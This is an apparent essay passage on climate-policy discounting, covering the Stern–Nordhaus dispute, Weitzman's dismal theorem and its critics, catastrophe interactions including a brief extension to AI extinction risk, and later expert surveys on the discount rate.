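Stern's values raise the price tenfold with no change to the climate science or to the cost of cutting emissions. At 2% growth, they also imply a return on capital of about 2%, well below the return Nordhaus observed.

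In one run, Nordhaus kept Stern's near-zero ρ but raised η to 3 so that the model again roughly matched observed returns. The carbon price fell back to $36.

The Ramsey formula explains why. Market data supply two numbers, the return on capital r and the growth rate g, but the formula has two unknowns, ρ and η. Rearranging it gives

η = (r − ρ)/g

so each value of ρ has its own matching η. With r at 5.5% and g at 2%, a ρ of 1.5% requires an η of 2, and a ρ of 0.1% requires an η of 2.7. Stern's η of 1 would require a ρ of 3.5%. An η of 3 would require a ρ of −0.5%, which gives later generations slightly more weight than the present one. Nordhaus's objection to Stern is that he chose ρ and η separately, and that the pair he chose does not fit the data.

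The $35 and $36 runs have the same discount rate only when growth is 1.4% a year. Compared with Nordhaus's standard run, the run with Stern's ρ and an η of 3 has a higher discount rate when growth is faster and a lower one when growth is slower. Growth in DICE slows over time, so these differences partly cancel. If growth stopped, the discount rate would be 1.5% in the standard run and 0.1% in the run with Stern's ρ.

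The same result also weakens any claim that markets reveal what people owe to the future. Dietz and his co-authors list necessary conditions for inferring ethical values from people's behaviour, and one is that only one set of values fits the behaviour. Nordhaus's own runs fail this condition, because a ρ of 0.1% and a ρ of 1.5% fit the market about equally well, even though the lower rate gives the welfare of someone a century from now about four times the weight. The choice makes almost no difference to the carbon price but a large difference to the value of a year of life in the next century, which we cannot infer from returns on capital.

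### Hope's replication

Nordhaus also cited results from PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), the model Stern's team used for its damage estimates. Chris Hope, the Cambridge researcher who developed PAGE, co-wrote the team's defence, *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, with Dietz and other colleagues. Nordhaus reported that when Hope replaced his usual ρ with Stern's, the social cost of carbon, meaning the present value of the damage done by one more ton of emissions, rose from $43 to $364 per ton of carbon.

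Hope and Newbery's own paper gives slightly different figures. They ran PAGE a thousand times, drawing about thirty uncertain inputs from probability distributions. With ρ between 1% and 3% and η between 0.5 and 1.5, the average social cost was $43, and 90% of the runs fell between $10 and $130. With ρ at 0.1%, the average was $330, and 90% of the runs fell between $65 and $870. Stern's team had obtained $312 after updating some of the science. Hope and Newbery conclude that the gap between their estimate and Stern's is "almost entirely" due to ρ.

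They also tested the effect of updating only the climate science. Using two newer estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles raised the $43 figure to $68 and $90. Updating the science could therefore double the result, while changing ρ multiplied it by almost eight.

Hope's work supports the DICE run with Stern's values, but it does not test the run with an η of 3, because η in PAGE never went above 1.5. A high social cost also does not always depend on Stern's exact parameters. Hope (2013) replaced them with ranges and updated other parts of the model, including the population forecast, and the average social cost rose to $106 per ton of carbon dioxide, from $81 in the version Stern's team had used. The increase reflects several changes, so it does not isolate the effect of discounting.

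### Which market return?

Nordhaus's method requires a single observed return, but returns differ between assets. Inflation-linked government bonds in Britain and the United States have paid about 1.5% a year above inflation over long periods, while shares have paid around 6% or 7%. With Nordhaus's η of 2 and growth of 2%, matching the bonds would require a ρ of −2.5%, which few people would accept as a description of human impatience.

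Shares pay more partly because they are risky, but the standard model cannot explain such a large gap. Hope and Newbery, following Weitzman, calculate that ordinary variation in growth should add less than 0.1 of a percentage point to the return on shares. The observed premium is 5 or 6 points. The simple Ramsey formula can therefore match the return on shares or the return on bonds, but not both.

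The relevant return depends on whether emissions cuts are worth most when the economy does well or when it does badly. If climate damage rises and falls with the size of the economy, money spent on preventing it carries the same kind of risk as shares, and Nordhaus's higher rate is appropriate. If the cuts are worth most when the economy has done badly, they resemble insurance, and a lower rate is appropriate, because people buy insurance even though it returns less on average than they pay for it.

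Taxes add another gap. If a factory earns 7% and the government takes a third of the profit, society gains 7% but the saver who paid for the factory receives only about 4.7%. If climate spending replaces investment in factories, society forgoes 7% a year on each dollar. If people pay for it by consuming less, 4.7% is a better measure of what they give up. Stern thought a carbon price would fall mainly on consumption, so he favoured the lower kind of rate even for those who insist on using market data.

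In his 2006 paper, Nordhaus mentions taxes, risk premiums and the puzzling gap between returns on shares and bonds, but says that his argument can ignore them. That is reasonable for his claim that Stern's ρ and η do not fit an economy with high returns on capital, but harder to defend once he uses a particular rate to set a carbon price. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, still blamed serious errors about discounting partly on economists overlooking the problems with market information. The division has lasted, and Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, treat market prices and ethics as the two dominant ways of choosing a rate.

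### The wrinkle experiment

Nordhaus then imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will do no harm until 2200, then reduce each year's consumption by 0.1% forever. He calculated in the 2007 article that, under Stern's parameters, people should pay 56% of one year's world consumption now to remove it.

The calculation takes only a few steps. With η at 1, losing 0.1% of consumption reduces a person's welfare by 0.001 units, however rich she is. With ρ at 0.1%, a constant yearly loss that starts 200 years from now and never ends has a present value of

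0.001 × e^(−0.001 × 200)/0.001 = 0.82 units.

Giving up a share p of one year's consumption reduces welfare by −ln(1 − p) units. Setting this equal to 0.82 gives p = 1 − e^(−0.82), or 56%. A tiny loss becomes this large because dividing by ρ = 0.001 adds up about a thousand years' worth of losses. Half of the total comes from losses after about the year 2900.

In the 2006 paper, Nordhaus used a wrinkle of only 0.01% of output and obtained a payment of 15% of a year's consumption, about $7 trillion. The formula above gives only 8% for a wrinkle of that size, so the earlier figure must depend on a further assumption.

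Arrow had made a similar point about low ρ in units of welfare, where η plays no part. Nordhaus measured the loss and the payment in consumption, so his result depends heavily on η. When η is above 1, a 0.1% loss matters less to people who are much richer. The table shows the justified payment for other values, assuming consumption grows at Stern's 1.3% a year forever.

| ρ | η | Share of one year's consumption |
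|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.02% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 0.01% |

Raising η to 2 removes the absurd result about as well as raising ρ to 1.5%. The wrinkle is therefore an objection to Stern's pair of values, and someone who accepts near-zero time preference can avoid it by also accepting Dasgupta's higher η.

A defender of Stern can also question whether the result is absurd. Much of the shock comes from assuming that people pay the whole amount in a single year. If the same loss of welfare were spread over fifty years, people would give up about 1.7% of consumption annually, not far above the 1% that Stern's team proposed to spend on climate change. A harm that lasts forever is also larger than it sounds. The example also assumes that scientists can predict a loss of one part in a thousand over many centuries, and that nobody will find a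 cheaper remedy in the two hundred years before it begins. With realistic uncertainty about either, the justified payment would shrink even at a ρ of 0.1%.

Nordhaus used the wrinkle to explain Stern's headline estimate. In one of the report's scenarios, climate damage is less than 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, but the report describes the average loss as equivalent to 14.4% of consumption, starting now and lasting forever. Stern's team modelled damage only to 2200 and assumed that the percentage loss in that year would continue indefinitely. Hope and Newbery cite the economist Gary Yohe's calculation that, with Stern's ρ of 0.1%, 55% of the total damage in present value comes after 2200, compared with 19% when ρ is 1% and 8% when it is 2%.

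### The hair-trigger warning

Nordhaus's last objection was that near-zero discounting puts present decisions on a "hair trigger". Stern's ρ gives people living three hundred years from now most of the weight of people alive today, so a small change in a very uncertain forecast can justify a drastic step now. At Nordhaus's ρ, a speculative danger to those future people has little effect on policy.

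His most alarming example was preventive war. A government that hardly discounts the future might attack a rival now because other countries could acquire nuclear weapons a century later. The war would certainly kill people, while its benefit would depend on a guess about the next century's politics. Nordhaus doubted that the world would survive for long if military planners reasoned this way.

The planner in this example gives full weight to the distant benefits of war but forgets its distant costs. A war could leave centuries of hostility, encourage other countries to arm and set a precedent for further attacks. A low ρ gives these effects more weight too. If the planner has no good reason to think that the war would make the next century safer, the long-run effects give her no reason to start it, and the immediate deaths remain a strong reason not to. Following Cowen and Parfit's advice,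 she should allow for uncertainty directly, by giving unreliable forecasts less influence, instead of reducing the value of everyone who lives later.

The warning still matters in practice, because governments are often overconfident in their forecasts, and a higher ρ limits the harm from bad long-range predictions. But a higher ρ offers almost no protection against bad predictions about the near future. A threat expected in ten years keeps 86% of its weight at Nordhaus's ρ and 99% at Stern's, so a planner who wrongly believes that a rival is about to acquire a decisive weapon would reach nearly the same decision with either value.

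## Weitzman's case that catastrophic tails matter more than the rate

Martin Weitzman thought that Stern had discounted the future too little but might still have reached the right policy. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) called this being "right for the wrong reasons". He thought the right reason would be insurance. Homeowners buy fire insurance, although they will probably never claim, because a fire would ruin them. The world might likewise pay to cut emissions because of a small chance of a ruined climate.

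Weitzman used a simple calculation to show why he rejected Stern's formal argument. Suppose that spending 1% of output today prevents damage worth 5% of output in a century. Growth at rate g makes the later 5% larger, and discounting at rate r makes it count for less, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 5 × e^(100(g − r)). Stern's values give a ratio of 4.5, which easily justifies the spending. Weitzman's guess at the consensus values, with g at 2% and r at 6%, gives about 0.1, far too low to justify it. He found Stern's ρ and η too extreme to support such strong advice. He also suspected that Stern's team were really worried about catastrophe but could not express that worry in their model, so they accounted for it by using a low discount rate.

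Weitzman's advice in 2007 was milder than Stern's. He favoured steadily tightening emissions cuts over the next ten or twenty years while researchers looked for early signs of runaway warming and studied emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere. If the danger then looked serious, governments could cut emissions drastically.

### The unknown market rate

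Weitzman's doubts about Stern's rate gave Nordhaus only partial support, because Weitzman also doubted that anyone knew the right market rate. An economist who gives even odds to Stern's 1.4% and the conventional 6% should average the present values they produce, not the rates themselves. Damage of $1,000 in a century has a present value of $247 at 1.4% and about $2.50 at 6%, which averages to $125. A single rate of about 2.1% gives the same answer. Discounting at the midpoint, 3.7%, would give only $25.

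The right rate also depends on whether climate losses rise and fall with the economy, as the return on shares does. In most climate models they do, because a given amount of warming destroys a fixed share of output, and this implies discounting at the economy-wide return of about 7%. Weitzman thought modellers assumed this for convenience. Warming mainly threatens what he called "outdoor" activities, including farming, coastal life and enjoying nature, which have little connection with progress in computing or medicine. If the losses were unrelated to economic growth, the appropriate rate would be the return on safe assets, about 1%.

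For cases in between, he took a weighted average of the present values at 7% and 1%. With equal weights, the $1,000 is worth $184, the average of $0.91 and $368. That corresponds to a discount rate of 1.7%, close to Stern's, even though both inputs are market returns.

Weitzman also tried to choose ρ and η so that the standard model would reproduce both market returns. In that model, the extra return on shares equals η times the variance of growth. If annual growth has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, an extra return of 6 points requires an η of 150, and matching the safe return as well requires a ρ of 151% a year. At that rate, a person's welfare next year would count for less than a quarter of her welfare today. Nobody believes these values, which is a serious problem for the descriptive approach.

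Weitzman concluded that accounting for uncertainty about the discount rate lowers it from 6% or 7% to perhaps 2% to 4%. One explanation he offered for the low return on safe assets is that investors fear rare disasters missing from the historical record and pay for protection against them. If so, market data are already some evidence that the worst outcomes matter a great deal.

### The dismal theorem

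Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, turned this idea into a mathematical result he named the dismal theorem. His example was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Averaging 22 studies cited by the IPCC, he put the chance of warming above 7°C at about 5% and above 10°C at about 1%. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming would release from thawing soils and the seabed, and raised the two thresholds to 10°C and 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain" and said his argument did not depend on them.

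The model has two dates, the present and a time about two centuries later. Let consumption per person be 1 today and C at the later date, after climate damage. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to people then, so its value today is

e^(−ρT) × E[C^(−η)],

where T is the number of years between the dates and E stands for the average over all possible values of C, weighted by their probabilities. The more likely it is that future people will be desperately poor, the larger this average becomes.

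If Y is the logarithm of C, then C^(−η) equals e^(−ηY). Suppose Y follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean μ and standard deviation s are both known. The average of C^(−η) is then e^(−ημ + η²s²/2). This is finite because, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra unit of consumption rises.

In practice nobody knows s, so an economist has to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. A calm record may come from a stable world or from a lucky run in a dangerous one. To forecast Y, she has to average over every value of s that the record leaves possible. This mixes narrow bell curves with wide ones, and the wide ones supply almost all of the probability far from the centre. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. They shrink slowly, as a power of the distance from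 the centre, roughly 1/|Y|^(n + k), where k measures how much she knew before seeing the data. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes the distribution a bell curve.

As C approaches zero, Y falls without limit and e^(−ηY) grows exponentially. This growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline in probability, so probability multiplied by worth keeps rising and the average is infinite. Discounting multiplies this by e^(−ρT), which is 0.05 for two centuries at Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5%, so the average remains infinite. Weitzman therefore suggested that the discount rate might matter less than how bad the worst outcomes could be. He showed that the result holds even without a bell curve, as long as a scale such as s is unknown and people remain averse to risk however poor they become.

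An example with η set at 2 shows the difference between thin and fat tails. In both, the chance of consumption falling to a tenth of today's level is 1 in 100. The probabilities of larger falls shrink as they would along a bell curve in the thin tail, but only with the fourth power of the number of tenfold falls in the fat tail.

| Future consumption (today = 1) | Worth of an extra unit | Thin-tail probability | Thin: probability × worth | Fat-tail probability | Fat: probability × worth |
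|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1,600 | 6 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in a billion billion | almost 0 | 1 in 8,100 | 123 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 10³² | almost 0 | 1 in 25,600 | 3,906 |

The rows after the first add almost nothing when the tail is thin, but when it is fat, each one matters more than all the earlier rows combined. An economist cannot use data to decide how many rows to include, because nobody has observed any of these outcomes.

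### The cap

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that consumption cannot fall below a minimum, D, at which people die. He linked D to a parameter λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life and measured as a multiple of yearly consumption. For one person, published estimates put it at roughly 100. For civilisation as a whole he thought it should be much larger, but he could not say how much. The two are related by

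D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1)).

With η at 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption when λ is 100 and about 0.1% when λ is 1,000. Formally, the theorem is that as λ rises without limit, D approaches zero and the infinity returns.

In his numerical example, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, λ is 1,000 and η is 2. People would give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. His formulas simplify in this case. If q is the probability of the catastrophe, the share of consumption that people would pay is

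qλ/(1 + qλ).

If λ, the value placed on avoiding the catastrophe, is set at 100 and the probability stays the same, the payment drops to 33%.

The example ignores discounting, so it does not test whether the tail matters more than the discount rate. To include the rate, suppose the catastrophe would come 200 years from now, when people would otherwise be exactly as rich as today, and multiply qλ by e^(−200ρ). The shares that people would pay are then:

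| Discounting of welfare | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 83% |
| ρ = 0.1% (Stern) | 29% | 80% |
| ρ = 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 2% | 20% |

Moving from Stern's ρ to Nordhaus's reduces the payment at least as much as dividing λ by ten. The discount rate is clearly secondary only when there is no cap. Weitzman acknowledged that for any fixed λ, a catastrophe far enough in the future counts for almost nothing. His stronger point is that economists disagree about ρ only within a narrow range, whereas they have little idea what λ should be for civilisation.

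### Nordhaus's critique

Nordhaus published a critique of the theorem in 2009 and a fuller version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, in 2010. He agreed that analysts should take extreme outcomes seriously, but argued that the theorem's infinite result depends on special assumptions about both utility and probability.

The usual utility function makes zero consumption infinitely bad whenever η is above 1. Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under this function, people should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. No society behaves like this, and he thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

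He also tested how fat the tail has to be for the theorem to hold. Suppose the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Since an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−η), its average value is finite as long as η is less than k + 1. To estimate k, he examined ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, often because of war or turmoil in commodity prices. His estimates of k were mostly around 4. Even at k = 3, the theorem would require an η of at least 4, which he considered too high.

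This evidence is weaker than it looks. For declines of more than 70%, his estimate of k was only about 2.4, so an η of 3.4 would be enough, which is within the range of 2 to 4 that Gollier inferred from people's gambles. The sample also consists of national disasters, during which the rest of the world could still trade and send aid. Most importantly, Nordhaus applied the power law to consumption itself, while Weitzman applied it to the logarithm of consumption, which gives a much fatter tail. In Nordhaus's version with k at 3, a fall to a hundredth of today's consumption is 10,000 times less likely than a fall to a tenth, compared with only 16 times less likely in the fat tail of the example above. Data on past recessions cannot settle which assumption is right for events outside that record.

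Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. An infinite expected loss gives a government reason to act only if the government can change the probability of that loss. An asteroid too large to deflect adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the government spends, so it should not affect the budget. A cost-benefit analysis must compare the tail with and without a policy.

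He also disputed the climate numbers, arguing that averaging the 5% thresholds of 22 studies exaggerates the uncertainty, because scientists learn more from independent studies together than from any one of them. He derived an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12°C from ice cores covering 400,000 years, and cutting off the distribution there would remove the infinity.

### Weitzman's reply

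Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the earlier version of these objections. He granted that changing the utility function or cutting off the tail can remove the infinity, but this leaves a large finite number whose size depends on the exact change or cutoff. If two reasonable ways of cutting off the tail lead to very different policies, the analysis has not produced a reliable recommendation.

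A limit on temperature does not solve this problem, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. Many models reduce consumption by the factor 1/(1 + aT²), where T is now the warming in degrees and a is a constant fitted to estimates for 2°C or 3°C. Weitzman thought e^(−aT²) at least as plausible. If both formulas are set to give a loss of 2.5% at 2.5°C, both give a little under 10% at 5°C. At 20°C the usual formula gives a loss of 62% and Weitzman's gives 80%. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption at 20°C is worth nearly four times as much under his formula. Present-day evidence cannot distinguish between the two formulas. Weitzman added that Nordhaus used the same utility function in his own models, so rejecting it when it produced extreme results meant admitting that those models were fragile too.

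Nordhaus had also suggested that governments could adjust their policies as they learned more. Weitzman replied that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to reverse it, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after a century and about 20% after a thousand years.

This reply makes a narrower claim than the theorem. Weitzman no longer needs an infinite loss, only that reasonable treatments of the tail differ by enough to change policy, and his damage formulas are a good example. But sensitivity to the tail does not show that the right policy is drastic. Weitzman himself said that his argument did not require immediate radical cuts, and that economists should report how much their answers depend on guesses about the extremes.

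### Pindyck and Millner on valuing disaster

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit. With an upper limit, the expected value is finite even if the risk has a fat tail, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

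The table of tenfold falls illustrates this reversal if we assume that an extra unit is never worth more than 1,000. The fat tail then contributes 1 from its first row and about 0.8 from all the later rows, or about 1.8 in total. A 5% chance of consumption falling to a tenth, with no chance of anything worse, contributes 5. People would therefore have more reason to insure against this moderate disaster, even though its tail is as thin as possible. Pindyck's argument shows that a fat tail is neither necessary nor sufficient for strong action, but the result still depends on a cap, and he too has to decide where to set it.

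Antony Millner, later a co-author of *Choosing the Future*, reviewed the controversy in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He thought a more general version of Weitzman's model could overcome two common objections, that the theorem is irrelevant to policy and that the tails are not fat. He found the objection to the utility function much more convincing. Economists chose the standard function to describe ordinary changes in consumption, and they have little basis for using it to value the collapse of civilisation. Estimates of climate sensitivity cannot settle how bad such a collapse would be, because that is partly an ethical question.

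### From climate to AI extinction

Weitzman's list of other possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems" alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter), pandemics and nuclear proliferation. He felt that none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, but called this "little more than raw intuition". Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that justify attention to tails. Neither analysed the risk from computers.

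Weitzman gave reasons for only two of his comparisons. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to say that a very large asteroid is extremely unlikely to hit the Earth in the next two centuries. Nature has already tried countless mutations, so a genetically modified crop is unlikely to overrun wild species. In both cases, people have data or a general principle that gives them reason to think the danger is limited. He ranked climate change higher because it is an unprecedented experiment with neither. Advanced AI is similar. There is no record of past AI catastrophes and no accepted principle that rules them out, so his test gives no reason to put AI near the bottom of the list.

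The theorem fits extinction poorly, however. The infinity comes from people who are alive but have almost nothing, so that a little more consumption would be worth an enormous amount to them. After extinction, nobody is left to consume anything. The loss is the welfare that people would otherwise have had, which an economist can estimate by multiplying the number of lives, the years lost from each, and the value of a year. If those numbers are finite, so is the total loss, and the expected loss, which is that total multiplied by the probability of extinction, cannot be larger.

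Uncertainty about the probability also works differently for extinction. In the dismal theorem, uncertainty about the scale of the risk adds ever worse outcomes to the average. Extinction is a single outcome, so an economist can replace an uncertain probability with its average. Even odds on a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 10%, for example, give the same expected loss as a known risk of 5.05%. That average is about 50 times the lower figure, so a sceptic who is only half convinced should still act much as if the risk were substantial.

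An infinite loss could still arise in other ways. If humanity would otherwise last forever and ρ is exactly zero, the loss is infinite because the future has no end, whether or not the tail is fat. If advanced AI left people alive in extreme deprivation, as in Nordhaus's phrase about enslavement, the original mechanism could apply, because an extra unit of consumption might be worth an enormous amount to the survivors.

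The only part of Weitzman's argument that still applies to extinction itself is the dependence on the probability, q, and the cap, λ. When η is 2, people would pay a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove an immediate risk entirely. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates for AI.

| Probability of extinction | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
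| 5% | 83% | 98% |

Only the product of the probability and the value of survival matters, so a tenfold error in either does the same harm. Both errors are easy to make. An economist can therefore reject Weitzman's infinite expected loss and still find that a poorly known risk dominates the budget, which Nordhaus's hair-trigger warning was meant to prevent.

His objection about policy also applies here. A government can rarely remove a risk completely, and what it should pay depends on how much the probability falls. A safety measure that would not change the outcome is worth nothing, however large the danger. Reducing a 5% risk to 4.5% is worth about a third of consumption when λ is 100, roughly the same as eliminating a 0.5% risk.

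The cap also makes the discount rate matter again. A λ of 100 roughly covers the lives of people now alive, based on ordinary estimates of what they would pay for their own safety. Counting future generations too requires a larger λ, and how much larger depends on ρ, because an endless future is worth 15 times as much at Stern's ρ as at Nordhaus's. Weitzman's claim that the tail matters more than the rate is therefore more persuasive for an AI catastrophe expected soon if we count only present people than if we also count future generations.

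### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman suggested that each danger on his list might deserve its own analysis, but adding the results can give a total payment larger than people's entire consumption. Suppose that climate change and the seven other dangers each carry a 0.5% risk of extinction, with λ at 100. People would pay 33% of their consumption to remove any one of them, so eight such payments would total 267% of consumption. Applying the formula to the combined risk of about 4% gives a payment of about 80% for removing all eight.

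Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one, considered alone, is worth more than it costs. Each large payment leaves people poorer, so the next one is a greater sacrifice.

In their basic model, catastrophes strike independently and reduce consumption. With η at 2, preventing a catastrophe that people would pay 20% of consumption to avoid is worth as much to them as raising consumption by 25%, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. These gains add up across catastrophes, while the costs multiply. Suppose there are five such catastrophes and preventing each one costs 15% of consumption:

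| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption left after paying | Gain from prevention | Combined result (doing nothing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | × 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.72 | × 1.50 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.61 | × 1.75 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.52 | × 2.00 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.44 | × 2.25 | 0.998 |

Each of the five projects passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would pay 20% for something that costs 15%. But the best choice is to carry out only two of them, and carrying out all five is slightly worse than doing nothing. If different economists evaluated AI risk, pandemics and climate change separately, each would recommend paying for prevention, and none would notice that the combined programme was a mistake.

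How much this matters for AI depends on the cost of prevention. If each of the five projects cost 0.1% of consumption instead of 15%, paying for all of them would leave people with 99.5% of their consumption, and society should carry out every one. Evaluating each project separately is therefore adequate for a modest research budget, but not for a policy such as halting much of economic growth to avoid an AI catastrophe.

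Extinction risks interact in another way, because humanity has to survive all of them. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each carry an independent 10% risk of extinction, so the chance of surviving both is 81%. Removing only the AI risk raises that chance by 9 percentage points, to 90%. If governments have already removed the pandemic risk, removing the AI risk raises it by 10 points, from 90% to 100%. Progress against one risk therefore makes removing the other slightly more valuable, but the money already spent leaves less to pay for it.

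## What later evidence settled between Stern and Nordhaus

Economists agree much more about the discount rate for goods, r, than they did in 2007, but they still disagree about ρ. In the largest survey of specialists, most accepted a risk-free rate of 2% a year, a little above Stern's 1.4% and far below Nordhaus's 5.5%. Nordhaus later built a risk-free rate of 2% into his model, but added a risk premium that kept his overall rate high.

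### What discounting specialists recommend

In a survey published in 2001, Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists what real interest rate they would use to evaluate climate policy. Their answers ran from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%, and he did not ask for their reasons. For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed a smaller, more specialised group and asked about each part of the Ramsey formula separately. They identified 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000. By November 2014, 197 had replied, 185 of them with numbers. The respondents included twelve of the thirteen members of a panel that had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on discounting.

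Each respondent had to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects whose effects would last more than a century. They had to treat the benefits as certain, so the question was about the discount rate for a safe investment.

| Quantity | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| η | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth in consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
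| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0% to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0% to 10% |

More than three-quarters of the experts found a rate of 2% acceptable, and 92% would have been comfortable recommending some rate between 1% and 3%. The second figure overstates their agreement, because it includes both an expert who would accept at most 1% and one who would accept at least 3%. Damage of $1,000 a century away has a present value of $368 at 1% and $50 at 3%. That sevenfold difference is still large, though much smaller than the sixtyfold difference between Stern and Nordhaus.

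The experts disagreed much more about ρ. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% chose a value between zero and Stern's 0.1%, but a minority with high values pulled the mean up to 1.1%. Drupp and his co-authors therefore reject the IPCC's 2014 claim that economists broadly agreed on a ρ of zero or close to it. At the median of 0.5%, a person's welfare a century from now counts 61% as much as a person's welfare today, compared with 90% at Stern's ρ and 22% at Nordhaus's.

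The survey also asked how much weight governments should give to justice towards future generations and how much to expected market returns. Four out of five experts wanted both to count, and the average weight on justice was 62%. The more weight experts put on justice, the lower the discount rate they recommended. Extended to the extremes, this relationship implies that a purely prescriptive expert would choose about 1.5% and a purely descriptive one about 3.5%. That two-point gap is half the size of the one between Stern and Nordhaus.

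Few of the experts simply applied the Ramsey formula. Their own values for ρ, η and growth imply an average rate of 3.5%, more than a percentage point above what they recommended. Many explained in comments that the formula leaves out uncertainty, or that nature will become scarcer and so more valuable. Experts who mentioned scarcity recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the others, which supports Stern's argument that money set aside today will buy less environmental repair later.

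Only 30% of the economists contacted gave numbers, though Drupp and colleagues found no sign that nonresponse biased the recommended rate in either direction. A survey can show only what specialists would accept. Many accepted 2% as a compromise between ethical views and market forecasts that they continued to dispute.

### The philosophers' answer

Economists have written almost all official guidance on discounting, although their training doesn't make them experts on what one generation owes another. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, therefore put similar questions to philosophers who work on discounting. Only 29 took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. As a group, they also strongly supported a rate of 2%. When the researchers put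 each profession's views into an updated version of DICE, both sets of views supported climate policies in line with the United Nations targets.

The philosophers' reasons differed from the economists' and from one another's. One held that people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to those close to them, which is similar to what Beckerman and Hepburn had argued from Hume. Nesje and colleagues warn that agreement on 2% hides important differences about how to bring ethics into climate policy. Philosophers who reject Stern's impartiality can still support his kind of policy, so their agreement on the rate does not show that they accept his ρ.

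### Falling interest rates

Market evidence moved the descriptive side towards Stern. *The Rising Cost of Climate Change* (Bauer and Rudebusch, 2023) argues that any market-based discount rate must start from the equilibrium real interest rate, the level to which inflation-adjusted interest rates tend to return after temporary shocks. Models that allow this equilibrium rate to shift show a marked decline since the 1990s, which lowers discount rates at every horizon and substantially raises the social cost of carbon.

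Past returns can hide this decline. Drupp and colleagues cite average returns on government bonds worldwide of 1.8% a year above inflation from 1900 to 2016, but 4.8% after 2000. The later returns were higher partly because interest rates were falling, which raises the price of existing bonds. Investors who buy at the higher price earn less from then on, so a discount rate calibrated to the 4.8% would be too high.

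Evidence did most to settle this part of the dispute. Nordhaus's method requires the discount rate to follow the market, so when safe returns fall, his rate should fall too, whatever anyone thinks about future generations. But interest rates could rise again, for instance if investors came to expect much faster growth from AI, and his method would then require a higher discount rate.

### Rates that decline with the horizon

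Stern and Nordhaus are usually compared at a single rate each, but Weitzman's method of averaging present values leads to lower rates for more distant benefits. Suppose an official gives even odds to Stern's 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5%. The single rate that produces the same average depends on how far away the benefit is:

| Years until the benefit | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 2.5% |
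| 100 | 2.1% |
| 200 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 1.5% |

For a benefit ten years away, both rates contribute a good deal to the average. For a benefit a century away, the higher rate reduces the value to almost nothing, so 98% of the average comes from the lower rate. The official's view of each rate and her concern for distant people are the same in both cases.

Uncertainty about economic growth has a similar effect if it persists. When good and bad years follow each other at random, they largely cancel out over a century. With η at 1 and annual growth varying by about 2 percentage points, the correction to the Ramsey formula lowers the discount rate by only 0.04 of a point. But economists may be wrong about average growth for the whole century, and that error compounds every year. The correction is then ½η²σ²t, where σ is the uncertainty in average growth and t is the number of years. With η at 1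 and σ at 1 percentage point, it lowers the rate by half a point for benefits a century away and by a full point for benefits two centuries away.

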